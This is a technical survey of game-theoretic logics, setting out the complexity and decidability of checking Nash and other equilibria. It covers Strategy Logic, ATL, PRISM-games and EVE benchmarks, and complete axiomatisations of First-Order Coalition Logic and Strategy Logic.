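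| **Memoryless, deterministic** | decidable | in EXPTIME and PSPACE-hard |

Exponential memory is enough for a formula of Probabilistic Strategy Logic if every temporal operator directly follows a probability operator and probability operators are nested only to a fixed depth. The equilibrium formula meets both conditions when the goals are simple, such as reaching a state. Gerlach and colleagues show that the problem is PSPACE-complete for HyperSt² with deterministic memoryless strategies if the number of copies is fixed.

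Model checking for Probabilistic Strategy Logic is undecidable even with a single player, so equilibrium is not the only source of undecidability. The formulas involved ask for a strategy that meets several conditions, possibly nested, of the form "the probability of reaching φ is greater than c" or "equals c". Checking what players can force is easier if they can see the state. Model checking for rPATL*, which extends probabilistic ATL with expected rewards and free combinations of temporal operators, is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as for ATL*. If players cannot fully observe the state but remember everything they have seen, even forcing by a single player is undecidable in general, according to *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2023). *Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability* (2024) uses variables for what a player does after each observation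 to show that memoryless strategies restore decidability under partial observation too.

### How equilibria can encode a computation

Bouyer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide whether a three-player game with terminal rewards has a mixed equilibrium in which a given player gets the highest possible payoff. The games involve no chance apart from the players' own randomisation. An earlier proof for turn-based games needed 14 players.

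The proof turns a two-counter machine into a game. Such a machine is a simple program that can raise and lower two counters and test whether each is zero. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it can run for ever.

- **Storing the counters.** The payoffs of players 1 and 2 always sum to 8, so one number x, with payoffs 4 + x and 4 − x, describes both. If the counters stand at c and d, one can take x = 1/(2ᶜ · 3ᵈ).
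- **Changing a counter.** A small subgame links the value of x before a step to the value after it. For instance, it can require the earlier value to be twice the later one, so that x is halved, which adds 1 to the first counter.
- **Testing for zero.** The first counter is at zero exactly when x = 1/3ⁿ for some n. A separate subgame has equilibria with exactly these values. Another subgame compares two values and has a suitable equilibrium only if they are equal.

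The players keep to these rules because players 1 and 2 can each stop the game at certain points, which gives player 3 nothing. To get the highest payoff, player 3 has to randomise so that neither gains by stopping. Whatever one gains, the other loses, so only one exact probability works. An equilibrium remains an equilibrium after every history that it makes possible, so the same conditions apply again at the next step. The game therefore has an equilibrium of the required kind exactly when the machine can run for ever.

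Player 3's probabilities depend on the counters, which can grow without limit, so the construction needs strategies with memory. Requiring finite memory makes the problem decidable only if the size of the memory also has a fixed bound.

Bouyer and colleagues use the hide-or-run game to extend the undecidability result to equilibria with no condition on payoffs. They combine it with the game above so that player 3 can take the runner's role instead, which guarantees almost the highest payoff. Any equilibrium of the combined game must then give player 3 the highest payoff, so it is also undecidable whether an equilibrium exists at all. The combined game uses a negative payoff, as hide-or-run does.

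Ummels and Wojtczak (2011) show in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* that, when payoffs are long-run averages, the existence of an equilibrium is undecidable for randomised strategies but decidable for pure ones, even with a condition on the payoffs. But Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini (2025) note in *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* that the problem with payoff conditions is undecidable for pure strategies too when the game itself contains chance moves.

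### Approximate equilibria and fixed horizons

Asadi and colleagues study turn-based games with chance moves and terminal rewards, and allow only memoryless strategies. Equilibria always exist in these games if players may use memory, but they may be bad for everyone, so the useful question is whether one exists with payoffs in given ranges. For memoryless strategies, this question is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Even with four players, an equilibrium may require irrational probabilities.

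Asadi and colleagues therefore look for an ε-equilibrium whose payoffs may miss the given ranges by up to ε. If an exact equilibrium with the required payoffs exists, their method finds an approximate one. If no suitable approximate one exists, it reports failure. If a suitable approximate one exists but an exact one doesn't, either answer counts as correct.

The method guesses a profile and checks for each player whether some other strategy would gain more than ε. With the other players' strategies fixed, this check is a question about a Markov decision process and takes one call to a procedure for NP problems. The profile is hard to write down because some exact equilibria need probabilities as small as 1 divided by 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which has about 2ⁿ digits after the binary point. Asadi and colleagues give an example with five players and show that probabilities never need to be smaller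 than this order. They write such numbers in floating point, so that only the exponent, which has about n digits, has to be stored. The approximate problem is still NP-hard.

When the number of rounds is fixed, an equilibrium always exists, because backward induction finds one. In hide-or-run with n rounds left, the runner should run with probability 1/(n + 1) and the shooter should shoot with the same probability, which makes the runner safe with probability n/(n + 1). With 99 rounds, the runner runs and the shooter shoots in the first round with probability 1/100 each, and the runner is safe with probability 0.99. As n grows, these strategies approach ones where the runner always hides and the shooter always waits, which give the runner 0 in the endless game.

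Rajasekaran and Vardi study how hard it is to check whether a given profile is an equilibrium when each player wants to reach certain states within a fixed number of rounds. The number of rounds is written in binary, so a short input can specify a very long game, with 20 digits enough for a million rounds. They prove that checking for Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, while checking for subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE, even though subgame perfection is the stricter concept. Subgame perfection can be tested by checking changes to single moves, as in backward induction. A Nash equilibrium may include poor moves at positions that play never reaches, so the test has to find a player's best combination of changes over the whole game. They describe parts of this computation as inherently sequential.

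### Equilibria in PRISM-games

PRISM-games is a program that checks formulas in stochastic games and computes strategies. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022), users describe a game as a set of modules, each with variables that take finitely many values. The program then constructs every state of the game, and with ten variables of ten values each there can be as many as ten billion. Users can simulate the resulting strategies or export them.

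Its language extends probabilistic ATL with an operator for equilibria between two opposing coalitions C and D:

⟨⟨C : D⟩⟩max≥x (P[ψ₁] + P[ψ₂]).

Here ψ₁ is C's goal and ψ₂ is D's. Gerlach and colleagues explain that the operator considers subgame-perfect ε-equilibria and selects one with the highest sum of the two probabilities. The formula is true if this sum is at least x. In the entry game with the goals F peace and G¬war, it is true for x = 2, because entering and accommodating achieves both goals. The formula can be true even if the players do worse in other equilibria, because the operator selects the best one.

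*Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) extends the method to more than two coalitions and applies it to several case studies. It focuses on a variant of stopping games, in which play ends with probability 1 whatever the players do. Hide-or-run is not a stopping game, because both players can wait forever.

PRISM-games also computes correlated equilibria, in which each player receives a recommended action from a common random signal and nobody gains by ignoring it. To find those that make the players' payoffs as equal as possible, it uses Z3, a general solver for logical and arithmetical constraints, because the problem does not reduce directly to linear programming.

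Gerlach and colleagues translate the equilibrium operator for probabilities into HyperSt², using extra copies of the game to compare the selected equilibrium with all others. Their translation does not cover formulas with an equilibrium operator inside another equilibrium operator or a forcing operator. Whether HyperSt² can express these formulas is an open question.

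## How hard is it to check a formula in a given game?

Model checking for ATL takes polynomial time. The algorithm enlarges or shrinks a set of states until the set stops changing. Strategy Logic can express equilibrium, which ATL cannot, but its model checking is non-elementary. Several other languages lie between these two, and the complexity of their model checking varies widely.

### What each language allows

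**First-Order Coalition Logic** describes play one round at a time, with variables for moves. Catta, Galimullin and Murano (2025), in *First-Order Coalition Logic*, write ((x, y))φ for "φ is true in the next state if player 1 makes move x and player 2 makes move y". If p means that the coins match, this formula means that matching pennies has a pure equilibrium, and it is false:

∃x∃y((∃z((z, y))p → ((x, y))p) ∧ (∃z((x, z))¬p → ((x, y))¬p)).

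The language has no formula for "player 1 can eventually make p true", because each formula covers only a fixed number of rounds. Checking whether a formula of the language holds in a given game (model checking) is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can try combinations of moves one at a time and reuse the same memory, but it may have to try very many of them if the formula has many quantifiers.

**Strategy Logic with simple goals** requires a full set of quantifiers and bindings in front of every temporal operator. An example from Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, in *Strategy Logic with Simple Goals*, concerns a voter under pressure from a coercer:

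∀x∃y∀z (coercer, x)(voter, y)(others, z) F(voted ∧ ¬punished).

It means that for every strategy of the coercer, the voter has a reply that lets them vote as they intended and escape punishment, whatever the others do. ATL cannot express this, because its operators allow only one switch between "some strategy" and "every strategy". ATL also disallows the formula ∃x∀y (1, x)(2, y)(F left ∧ F right), because its two temporal operators share one set of quantifiers.

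The model-checking algorithm is the same as for ATL, except for the test that decides whether to add a state to the set. In the voting example, a state is added if, for every move of the coercer, the voter has a move such that every move of the others leads into the set. The problem is P-complete, as it is for ATL. Belardinelli and colleagues connect such formulas with Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower picks a best reply. The formula captures the order of commitment, but because it has only one goal, it cannot express that the coercer's strategy is the best available.

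**One-goal Strategy Logic** allows any combination of temporal operators after the quantifiers and bindings, including F left ∧ F right. It does not allow the equilibrium formula, which compares a player's result under one strategy profile with their result when they deviate and the other players keep the same strategies. Mogavero and colleagues prove that model checking for One-goal Strategy Logic is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as for ATL*.

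**Boolean-goal Strategy Logic** allows such comparisons, so it includes the formula for Nash equilibrium. It excludes the formula for subgame-perfect equilibrium, which reassigns the players their original strategies in the middle of play. Mogavero and colleagues could only place the complexity of checking formulas in this fragment between 2EXPTIME and non-elementary. Malvone (2017), in *Strategic Reasoning in Game Theory*, reports a later proof that it is non-elementary.

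| Logic | What it can express about equilibrium | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| **ATL** | only what coalitions can force | P-complete |
| **Strategy Logic, simple goals** | replies to other players' strategies, but no comparison of profiles | P-complete |
| **First-Order Coalition Logic** | pure equilibrium in one round | PSPACE-complete |
| **ATL\*** | only what coalitions can force | 2EXPTIME-complete |
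| **Strategy Logic, one goal** | replies, with any temporal goal, but no comparison of profiles | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| **Strategy Logic, Boolean goals** | pure equilibrium | non-elementary |
| **Full Strategy Logic** | pure and subgame-perfect equilibrium | non-elementary |

### Why alternating quantifiers are expensive

Suppose a lone player switches a light on or off in every round, and p is true when it is on. Take the formula

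∀x∃y ((1, x)XXp ↔ (1, y)Xp).

The formula means that for every strategy x there is a strategy y that turns the light on in the first round exactly when x turns it on in the second. This is true, but y's first move depends on x's move in the second round, so knowing x's first move is not enough to choose y.

The general algorithm therefore has to handle whole strategies. It unfolds the game into the tree of all histories and labels each history with the moves that x and y prescribe there. A tree automaton, a device with finitely many internal states, reads the labelled tree from the root and accepts or rejects it. The algorithm then removes the quantifiers from the inside out:

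1. The first automaton tests the part without quantifiers. One copy of it follows the moves of x for two rounds, and another follows the moves of y for one round.
2. To remove ∃y, the algorithm erases the labels for y and lets the automaton guess them. Two copies at the same history might guess different moves, although a strategy prescribes only one. The algorithm first has to merge the copies into a single one that keeps track of them all. If the automaton had n states, the new one may need about 2ⁿ.
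3. Since ∀x means ¬∃x¬, the algorithm negates the result, merges the copies again, erases the labels for x and negates once more. The second merger adds another exponential.

Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind can share a merger, but every switch between ∃ and ∀ requires a new one. If each merger turned n states into 2ⁿ, an automaton with three states would grow to 8, then to 256, and then to a number with 78 digits. No algorithm can avoid this growth in general. Mogavero and colleagues prove that formulas with k switches can require memory that is a tower of k exponentials. All of this growth comes from the formula, and for any fixed formula, the time is polynomial in the size of the game.

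One-goal formulas are easier to check because they describe a single run. Mogavero and colleagues prove that in ∀x∃y (1, x)(2, y)ψ, the move y makes at each history can depend only on the move x makes at that history, and that the same holds for one-goal formulas with any number of quantifier alternations. An automaton can therefore choose moves history by history instead of guessing whole strategies. Its size is exponential in the size of the formula, however often the quantifiers alternate, and testing whether it accepts anything brings the total to 2EXPTIME.

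### Rational verification

The equilibrium formula belongs to a fragment whose model-checking problem is non-elementary, but its quantifiers alternate only once, from "some profile" to "every deviation". A dedicated algorithm can test for equilibria with the same complexity as ATL* model checking.

*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) presents such an algorithm as part of rational verification, the problem of deciding whether a temporal property φ is true in some or every equilibrium of a game. Ordinary verification, by contrast, covers all runs, including those that occur only if players act against their own goals.

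The algorithm goes through every possible set of losers, the players whose goals fail. For each set it does the following:

1. For each loser j, it finds the states from which all the other players together can force j's goal to fail. This is a forcing problem for two sides, the others against j.
2. It deletes every state outside these sets, and every combination of moves from which a loser could deviate to a state where the others can no longer stop them.
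3. It looks for a run through what remains that achieves the goals of all the other players.

If there is such a run, there is an equilibrium in which everyone follows it. If a loser deviates, the others switch to the strategy that makes that player's goal fail. The winners have no reason to deviate. Strategies must be able to depend on past moves, so that the others can tell who deviated.

In the entry game with turns, where the entrant's goal is F peace and the incumbent's is G¬war, there are four sets to try:

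| Losers | Run required | Can the other player punish a deviation? | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **nobody** | peace | no need | yes |
| **entrant** | out | yes, the incumbent can fight after entry | yes |
| **incumbent** | both war and peace, which is impossible | – | no |
| **both** | war | no, the incumbent could accommodate | no |

The property F peace is therefore true in some equilibrium but not in every one.

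To find an equilibrium in which φ is true, the algorithm also requires the run in step 3 to satisfy φ. To decide whether φ is true in every equilibrium, it searches for one that satisfies ¬φ. If the game has no equilibrium, φ is trivially true in every equilibrium.

The algorithm first converts each goal into an automaton that reads the run and combines these automata with the game. Each state then records how far every goal has progressed, and whether a goal succeeds depends only on which states recur forever. Punishment therefore does not depend on what happened before the deviation. The conversion takes the most time, and the total time is polynomial in the number of states, exponential in the number of players and doubly exponential in the length of the goals. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is 2EXPTIME-complete, even with two players. It is undecidable for more than two players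 if they cannot fully observe the game. Malvone shows that deciding whether there is exactly one equilibrium is also in 2EXPTIME.

Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge (2020), in *Multi-Player Games with LDL Goals over Finite Traces*, consider goals that players must achieve after some finite number of rounds. Their goal language can express conditions that linear temporal logic cannot, such as "client 1 uploads in every odd round until the download is complete". Deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium is still in 2EXPTIME, while checking whether a given profile is an equilibrium is PSPACE-complete.

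Restricting the language helps more than restricting the length of play. According to *On computational tractability for rational verification* (2019), rational verification takes only polynomial space, or even polynomial time, in several restricted settings. One restriction allows only properties like the assumption in the train example, that if some things happen infinitely often, so do others. Another allows only players who care about their average payoff per round.

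### Equilibria with given payoffs in one-shot games

In a payoff table with few players, it is easy to find the pure equilibria by checking each cell. A mixed equilibrium always exists, by Nash's theorem, but it is hard to decide whether there is one that meets a given condition, such as giving player 1 at least a certain payoff.

For two players this problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because, once we guess which pure strategies each player uses, we only have to solve linear inequalities. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) shows that it is NP-hard by turning a propositional formula into a game. The formula has n variables and is a conjunction of clauses such as (v₁ ∨ ¬v₂).

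- Each player can name a literal, meaning a variable or its negation. Both get 1 if their literals do not contradict each other.
- A player can instead name a clause. Against a literal, this pays 2 if the literal is not in the clause and 2 − n if it is. Naming a variable works in a similar way and keeps the opponent from neglecting any variable.
- There is also a fallback strategy. If both players choose it, they are in an equilibrium and get 0 each.

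Suppose an assignment makes the formula true, and both players mix evenly over its n true literals. Each gets 1. Every clause contains at least one of these literals, so naming a clause pays at most

(1/n)(2 − n) + ((n − 1)/n) · 2 = 1,

and nobody gains by switching. If the assignment makes some clause false, naming that clause pays 2, so the profile is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium in which player 1 gets at least 1 therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The same game shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether there is more than one equilibrium, or whether a player uses a particular strategy in any of them.

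With three or more players, the problem is at least as hard as with two, since adding a player with only one strategy changes nothing. But equilibria may require irrational probabilities, as in the game with √51, so an algorithm cannot simply guess an equilibrium and write its probabilities as fractions. The condition is still a sentence about real numbers, so the problem is no harder than deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which can be done with polynomial memory.

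### Short descriptions of large games

These results give running time in terms of the size of a complete list of the cells or transitions. But a Boolean game can be described by goals that are far shorter than its payoff table, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the table may be slow relative to the size of that description.

Deciding whether a Boolean game has a pure equilibrium is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above NP. Guessing a profile is no longer enough, because each player has exponentially many deviations to rule out. *The complexity of decision problems about equilibria in two-player Boolean games* (Ianovski and Ong, 2018) proves that deciding whether such a game has a mixed equilibrium within given payoff bounds is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The upper bound follows from writing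 out the whole payoff table and running the NP algorithm on it. The lower bound holds because a mixed strategy assigns probabilities to exponentially many pure strategies, so it can record every step of an exponentially long computation.

Players in a Boolean game either win or lose, but their expected payoffs can take other values when they randomise. In one of the games Ianovski and Ong use in their construction, *b* numbers are arranged in a circle. Player 1 picks *a* consecutive numbers, player 2 picks one number, and player 1 wins if player 2's number is among the *a* numbers. If *a* and *b* have no common factor, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random, and player 1 then wins with probability *a*/*b*.

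Games over time can also have short descriptions, since a program with n true-or-false variables can describe up to 2ⁿ states. In *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) compare, for several logics, how hard checking is when measured by the number of states and by the length of the description. Their result for Strategy Logic concerns memoryless strategies and players who may not see the whole state.

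| Problem | Game listed in full | Short description |
|---|---|---|
| **ATL model checking** | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| **Pure equilibrium in a one-shot game** | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| **Two-player mixed equilibrium with payoff bounds** | NP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| **Strategy Logic with knowledge, memoryless strategies** | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |
| **Existence of equilibrium with temporal goals** | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

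AEXP(poly) allows exponential time and polynomially many switches between "some choice" and "every choice". The last row does not change because the goals already require doubly exponential time, and writing out the states adds only a single exponential.

He and colleagues also correct an earlier result that, for games given by short descriptions, checking formulas of ATL with memoryless strategies and limited observation is NEXP-complete. The correct class consists of the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve by repeatedly consulting a solver for NEXP problems.

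### What the tools have handled

EVE, short for Equilibrium Verification Environment, implements the algorithm of Gutierrez and colleagues. MCMAS-SLK is the version of the model checker MCMAS for Strategy Logic with knowledge operators, and it considers only memoryless strategies. PRALINE computes equilibria for simpler kinds of goals.

Gutierrez and colleagues compared EVE with PRALINE and with MCMAS's checker for Strategy Logic on a desktop computer. In one test, servers either serve clients or exchange updates with one another, and each server's goal is to exchange updates infinitely often. The table shows how long each tool took to decide whether an equilibrium exists, with a limit of two hours.

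| Servers | States | Transitions | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 8 | 27 | 0.09 s | 0.33 s | 0.02 s |
| **4** | 16 | 81 | 0.42 s | 0.76 s | 761 s |
| **6** | 64 | 729 | 17 s | 255 s | over the limit |
| **8** | 256 | 6,561 | 4,697 s | over the limit | over the limit |

Checking a property of equilibria took longer. EVE needed 336 seconds with six servers to confirm that in every equilibrium at least one server serves clients infinitely often, and it timed out with seven.

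PRALINE and MCMAS cannot directly check whether a game has an equilibrium in which φ is true, so Gutierrez and colleagues added two players who each have a coin, as in matching pennies. One has the goal "φ is true or the coins match", and the other has "φ is true or the coins differ". Both succeed if φ is true, but if it is false, one of them fails and would do better by turning over their coin. The enlarged game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original has one in which φ is true.

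The tools can also disagree about whether a game has an equilibrium. On the pair of bisimilar three-player games where merging two states destroys the equilibrium, EVE found an equilibrium in both versions because its strategies can depend on past moves. PRALINE and MCMAS found none in the merged version. On a 12-state extension of the unmerged version, EVE and PRALINE found an equilibrium but MCMAS did not, because its strategies have no memory.

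In another test, two robots on a grid with obstacles each try to reach the opposite corner, and both must move in every round. On 7 × 7 grids, EVE took 18 seconds on average to decide whether an equilibrium exists, and 49 seconds to decide whether there is one in which the robots never collide. As the theory predicts, most of the time in these tests went into translating the goals and the game description rather than solving the translated game.

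In 2026, He and colleagues still name MCMAS and MCMAS-SLK as the relevant practical tools. Malvone and Stranieri point out in *Towards a Model Checking Tool for Strategy Logic with Simple Goals* that MCMAS's checker for one-goal formulas already works for this logic, since every simple-goal formula is a one-goal formula. If the formula also belongs to ATL, MCMAS's ATL checker uses less time and memory.

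## Which of these logics have complete proof systems?

Coalition Logic and ATL have complete axiomatisations, which means that every law expressible in the logic that holds in all games has a proof. Strategy Logic, which can express equilibrium in games over time, cannot have a complete axiomatisation. Model checking only checks a formula in one game at a time, so showing that a law holds in every game requires a proof.

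### Proofs and lists

If a logic has a complete axiomatisation, a machine can go through all finite texts in order of length, check whether each is a correct proof, and if so, print the formula it proves. Every valid formula eventually appears on this list, and no other formula does.

The converse also holds. Given a machine that lists the valid formulas, we can take as axioms, for each n, the conjunction of n copies of the nth formula on the list. To check whether a formula is one of these axioms, a second machine counts the copies, runs the list that far, and compares. Each valid formula follows from its axiom by propositional logic. So a logic has a complete axiomatisation exactly when a machine can list its valid formulas.

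A machine that lists the valid formulas does not by itself decide whether a given formula is valid. If the formula has not appeared after a million steps, it may be invalid or its proof may be long. If a second machine could list the invalid formulas, we could decide validity by running both until the formula appeared on one of the lists.

Every decidable logic has a complete axiomatisation, because we can take all valid formulas as axioms and use the decision procedure to check them. Such a system gives no insight into why the formulas are valid. Game Logic translates into the μ-calculus, which is decidable, so Game Logic is also decidable and has a complete axiomatisation of this kind. Parikh's conjecture concerns whether one particular short list of axioms and rules is complete.

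To prove that a logic has no complete axiomatisation, we have to show that no machine can list its valid formulas. We usually do this by translating into the logic another problem whose yes-instances are known to be impossible for a machine to list.

### First-Order Coalition Logic

In First-Order Coalition Logic with n players, the formulas that describe a round of play have the form ((t₁, …, tₙ))φ, where tᵢ is player i's action, given as a variable or the name of an action. The formula ∀xφ is true if φ is true whichever action replaces x, and ∃x is short for ¬∀x¬. All players have the same actions at every state.

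The equilibrium formula for matching pennies extends to n players with any goals γᵢ for the next state:

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ ⋀ᵢ (∃y((x₁, …, y, …, xₙ))γᵢ → ((x₁, …, xₙ))γᵢ).

Here y takes the place of xᵢ and the other players keep their actions.

To translate [C]φ from Coalition Logic, we use ∃ for the actions of C's members, followed by ∀ for everyone else's. There is no translation in the other direction, because a formula of the new language can give two players the same action. In matching pennies, with p for "the coins match", ∃x((x, x))¬p is false. If we swap the names of player 2's actions, so that "heads" now puts the coin down tails up, the formula becomes true. The swap does not affect what any coalition can force, so every formula of Coalition Logic has the same truth value in both games. Catta and colleagues use a pair of games like this to prove that their logic is strictly more expressive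 than Coalition Logic.

The proof system contains all propositional tautologies and four further axioms. In the table, **t** stands for t₁, …, tₙ, and φ[t/x] is φ with t in place of x.

| Name | Axiom | Meaning in a game |
|---|---|---|
| K | (((**t**))φ ∧ ((**t**))ψ) ↔ ((**t**))(φ ∧ ψ) | Two formulas are both true after a joint action exactly when their conjunction is. |
| N | ¬((**t**))φ ↔ ((**t**))¬φ | A joint action leads to exactly one next state, where φ is either true or false. |
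| E | ∀xφ → φ[t/x] | What holds for every action holds for the action t. |
| B | ∀x((**t**))φ → ((**t**))∀xφ, if x is not in **t** | Play never makes new actions available. |

There are three rules:

- modus ponens;
- from φ, derive ((**t**))φ;
- from φ → ψ[t/x], derive φ → ∀xψ, if t occurs in neither φ nor ψ.

The last rule, Gen, works when t occurs in neither φ nor ψ, because then whatever holds for t must hold for any action. The printed version requires only that t not occur in φ. This is too weak, because it would let us derive "every action leads to p, or t does not lead to p" from the tautology "t leads to p, or t does not lead to p". The completeness proof uses only the correct form of the rule.

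### A proof about forcing and equilibrium

The system can prove laws that connect forcing with equilibrium. Suppose two players play one round, player 1 wants p and player 2 wants ¬p. Let Eq(x, y) be short for

(∃z((z, y))p → ((x, y))p) ∧ (∃z((x, z))¬p → ((x, y))¬p),

which means that x and y form an equilibrium. Let a, b and c be names of different actions. The following derivation shows that if player 1 can force a win, the game has a pure equilibrium.

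1. ∀y((a, y))p → ((a, b))p, by E.
2. ∀y((a, y))p → ¬((a, c))¬p, by E and N.
3. ∀y((a, y))p → ∀z¬((a, z))¬p, by Gen from line 2.
4. ∀y((a, y))p → Eq(a, b). By line 1, the first half of Eq(a, b) has a true conclusion. By line 3, the second half has a false condition.
5. ∀y((a, y))p → ∃x∃yEq(x, y), because by E whatever is true of a named action is true of some action.
6. ∃x∀y((x, y))p → ∃x∃yEq(x, y), by Gen applied to the contrapositive of line 5.

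The same reasoning works if player 2 can force ¬p. Conversely, one player wins at any equilibrium, and the loser cannot change this by switching actions, so the winner's action forces the win. A pure equilibrium therefore exists in a one-round win-or-lose game exactly when one of the two players can force a win.

### Why the system is complete

Catta and colleagues prove completeness by building a game out of formulas. They start from a set of sentences that the system cannot refute and extend it in two steps:

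- **Witnesses.** They introduce infinitely many new names for actions. For every formula ∀xψ, they add ψ[a/x] → ∀xψ for some new name a. If ∀xψ is false, a then names a counterexample.
- **Decisions.** They add further sentences until the set contains either φ or ¬φ for every sentence φ.

The game's states are all the sets of this kind, and its actions are the names. From a state X, a joint action **a** leads to the set of all ψ for which X contains ((**a**))ψ. By axiom N, this set contains exactly one of ψ and ¬ψ for every sentence ψ.

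Axiom B ensures that the new set also has witnesses. Suppose ∀xψ is false at the next state. Then ((**a**))∀xψ is false at X, so by B, ∀x((**a**))ψ is false at X. Since X has witnesses, there is a name c for which ((**a**))ψ[c/x] is false at X, so ψ[c/x] is false at the next state. Once every state has witnesses, an induction on the length of formulas shows that each sentence is true at exactly the states that contain it.

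Because the formulas refer to actions directly, this proof does not have to recover strategies from coalitions' powers, as Pauly's proof for Coalition Logic does. The theorem also covers infinite sets of premises. Catta and colleagues know of no earlier complete axiomatisation of any variant of Strategy Logic.

### Complete but undecidable

No algorithm decides which formulas of First-Order Coalition Logic are satisfiable. The proof, which Mogavero and colleagues devised for Strategy Logic, starts with a formula that is true only in games with infinitely many actions. Let x < x′ be short for

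∃y(((x, y))p ∧ ((x′, y))¬p).

Suppose two players each name a whole number, and p is true if player 1's number is at most player 2's. Then x < x′ has its usual meaning, since player 2 can name x, which makes p true against x and false against x′. In this game, every action of player 1 has a greater one, and < is transitive. No game with finitely many actions has both properties, because a chain of ever greater actions would eventually repeat some action x. Transitivity would then give x < x, which requires p and ¬p to be true at the same state.

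The next step is a tiling problem, which is to decide whether unlimited copies of a finite set of square tiles with coloured edges can cover an infinite grid so that touching edges match. No algorithm can decide this for every set of tiles. In the game, each pair of actions (x, y) represents a cell of the grid, and the basic statements at the next state show which tile lies in that cell. A second order, on player 2's actions, gives the grid its vertical direction. Formulas then require each tile to match the tiles immediately to its right and above it.

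The printed formulas do not guarantee that an action has an immediate successor. In an order like the fractions, where there is always another action between any two, the matching conditions would hold trivially. We can repair this by adding a formula that requires every action to have an immediate successor. The whole formula is then satisfiable exactly when the tiles can cover the grid, so an algorithm for satisfiability would solve the tiling problem.

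First-Order Coalition Logic is therefore complete and undecidable. An algorithm can list the formulas that are true in all games, but no algorithm can list the formulas that are false in some game.

### The gap in the argument about Strategy Logic

Mogavero and colleagues had claimed a stronger result, that satisfiability in Strategy Logic is Σ¹₁-hard, which would have ruled out a complete axiomatisation. The class Σ¹₁ contains the questions of the form "is there a set of numbers that meets a certain condition?", where the condition itself quantifies only over numbers. They used a harder tiling problem, complete for Σ¹₁, in which one special tile also has to occur infinitely often in the first row. If a logic has a complete axiomatisation, then φ is satisfiable exactly when no number encodes a proof of ¬φ. This is a much simpler kind of question, so satisfiability in such a logic cannot be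 Σ¹₁-hard.

However, their formulas concern only the next round, so First-Order Coalition Logic can express them too. If the proof had been correct, First-Order Coalition Logic could not have had a complete axiomatisation either. In 2025 Catta and colleagues, who had found a complete axiomatisation of this logic, pointed out that the proof was incomplete.

The formulas require only that the ordered actions have no last element, but the proof numbers them 0, 1, 2, … as if this list had to include them all. After these actions there may be further ones, arranged like the integers. The formula about the special tile requires another occurrence after each one. The later occurrences may all lie among the extra actions, so the tile may appear only finitely many times, or not at all, in the part of the row numbered 0, 1, 2, ….

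Extra actions don't break the argument for the ordinary tiling problem, because any action and its successors already give an infinite row. So Strategy Logic was still undecidable, but whether it has a complete axiomatisation was open again. Mogavero and colleagues confirmed the gap. Catta and colleagues reported a general expectation that Strategy Logic has no complete axiomatisation, and that proving this would need more of the language than the operator "next".

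### Arithmetic inside Strategy Logic

In *Exact Complexity of the Satisfiability Problem for Strategy Logic*, Pshenitsyn (September 2026) proved that Strategy Logic has no complete axiomatisation. The AI models GPT 5.6-Sol and GPT 6-Astra generated the proof, which needs no temporal operator other than "next", and Pshenitsyn checked it. For every sentence θ of second-order arithmetic, a language with addition, multiplication and quantifiers over both whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, Pshenitsyn constructs a formula of Strategy Logic that is satisfiable exactly when θ is true.

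The construction uses games with five players: 1, 2, 3, b and c. In the simplest game, the actions are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. If players 1, 2 and 3 choose i, j and k in the first round, the game moves to state (i, j, k), whatever b and c do. In the second round, only the actions of b and c matter. Afterwards p is true if b's second action was odd, and q is true if c's was odd.

| Arithmetic | In the game |
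|---|---|
| the number n | the state (n, 0, 0) after one move |
| n = m + 1 | a basic statement marks the state (m, n, 0) |
| k = m + n | a second basic statement marks the state (m, n, k) |
| k = m · n | a third basic statement marks the state (m, n, k) |
| a set Y of numbers | a strategy Y for player b |
| n belongs to Y | p is true if play goes to (n, 0, 0) and b then follows Y |

The set of even numbers, for example, is a strategy that plays 1 at (0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0), (4, 0, 0) and so on, and plays 0 at (1, 0, 0), (3, 0, 0) and so on. A strategy can assign actions to histories in any way at all, so every set of numbers corresponds to at least one strategy, and the quantifier ∃Y can express "there is a set of numbers". If e is the strategy that always plays 0 and x is a strategy that starts with n, "n belongs to Y" becomes

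(1, x)(2, e)(3, e)(b, Y)(c, e) XXp.

The formula that Pshenitsyn constructs also has to exclude games in which this encoding would fail. It contains three kinds of conditions besides the translation of θ:

- **Free choice in the second round.** Player b's second action alone determines p and can make it true or false. The same holds for player c and q.
- **No influence in the first round.** The first actions of b and c must not affect which state comes next, because otherwise b's choice of a set could change the number. Strategy Logic cannot directly express that two states are the same, so the formula requires instead that b's strategy never affects q two moves later. If b's first action could lead to two different states, c could plan to make q true at one and false at the other, and b's strategy would then affect q. A similar condition applies to c's strategy and p.
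- **The laws of arithmetic.** These include the principle of induction, that a set contains every number if it contains 0 and the successor of each of its members.

Induction fills the gap in the tiling proof by ruling out extra elements after 0, 1, 2, …. The set {0, 1, 2, …} contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so by induction it contains everything that counts as a number in the game.

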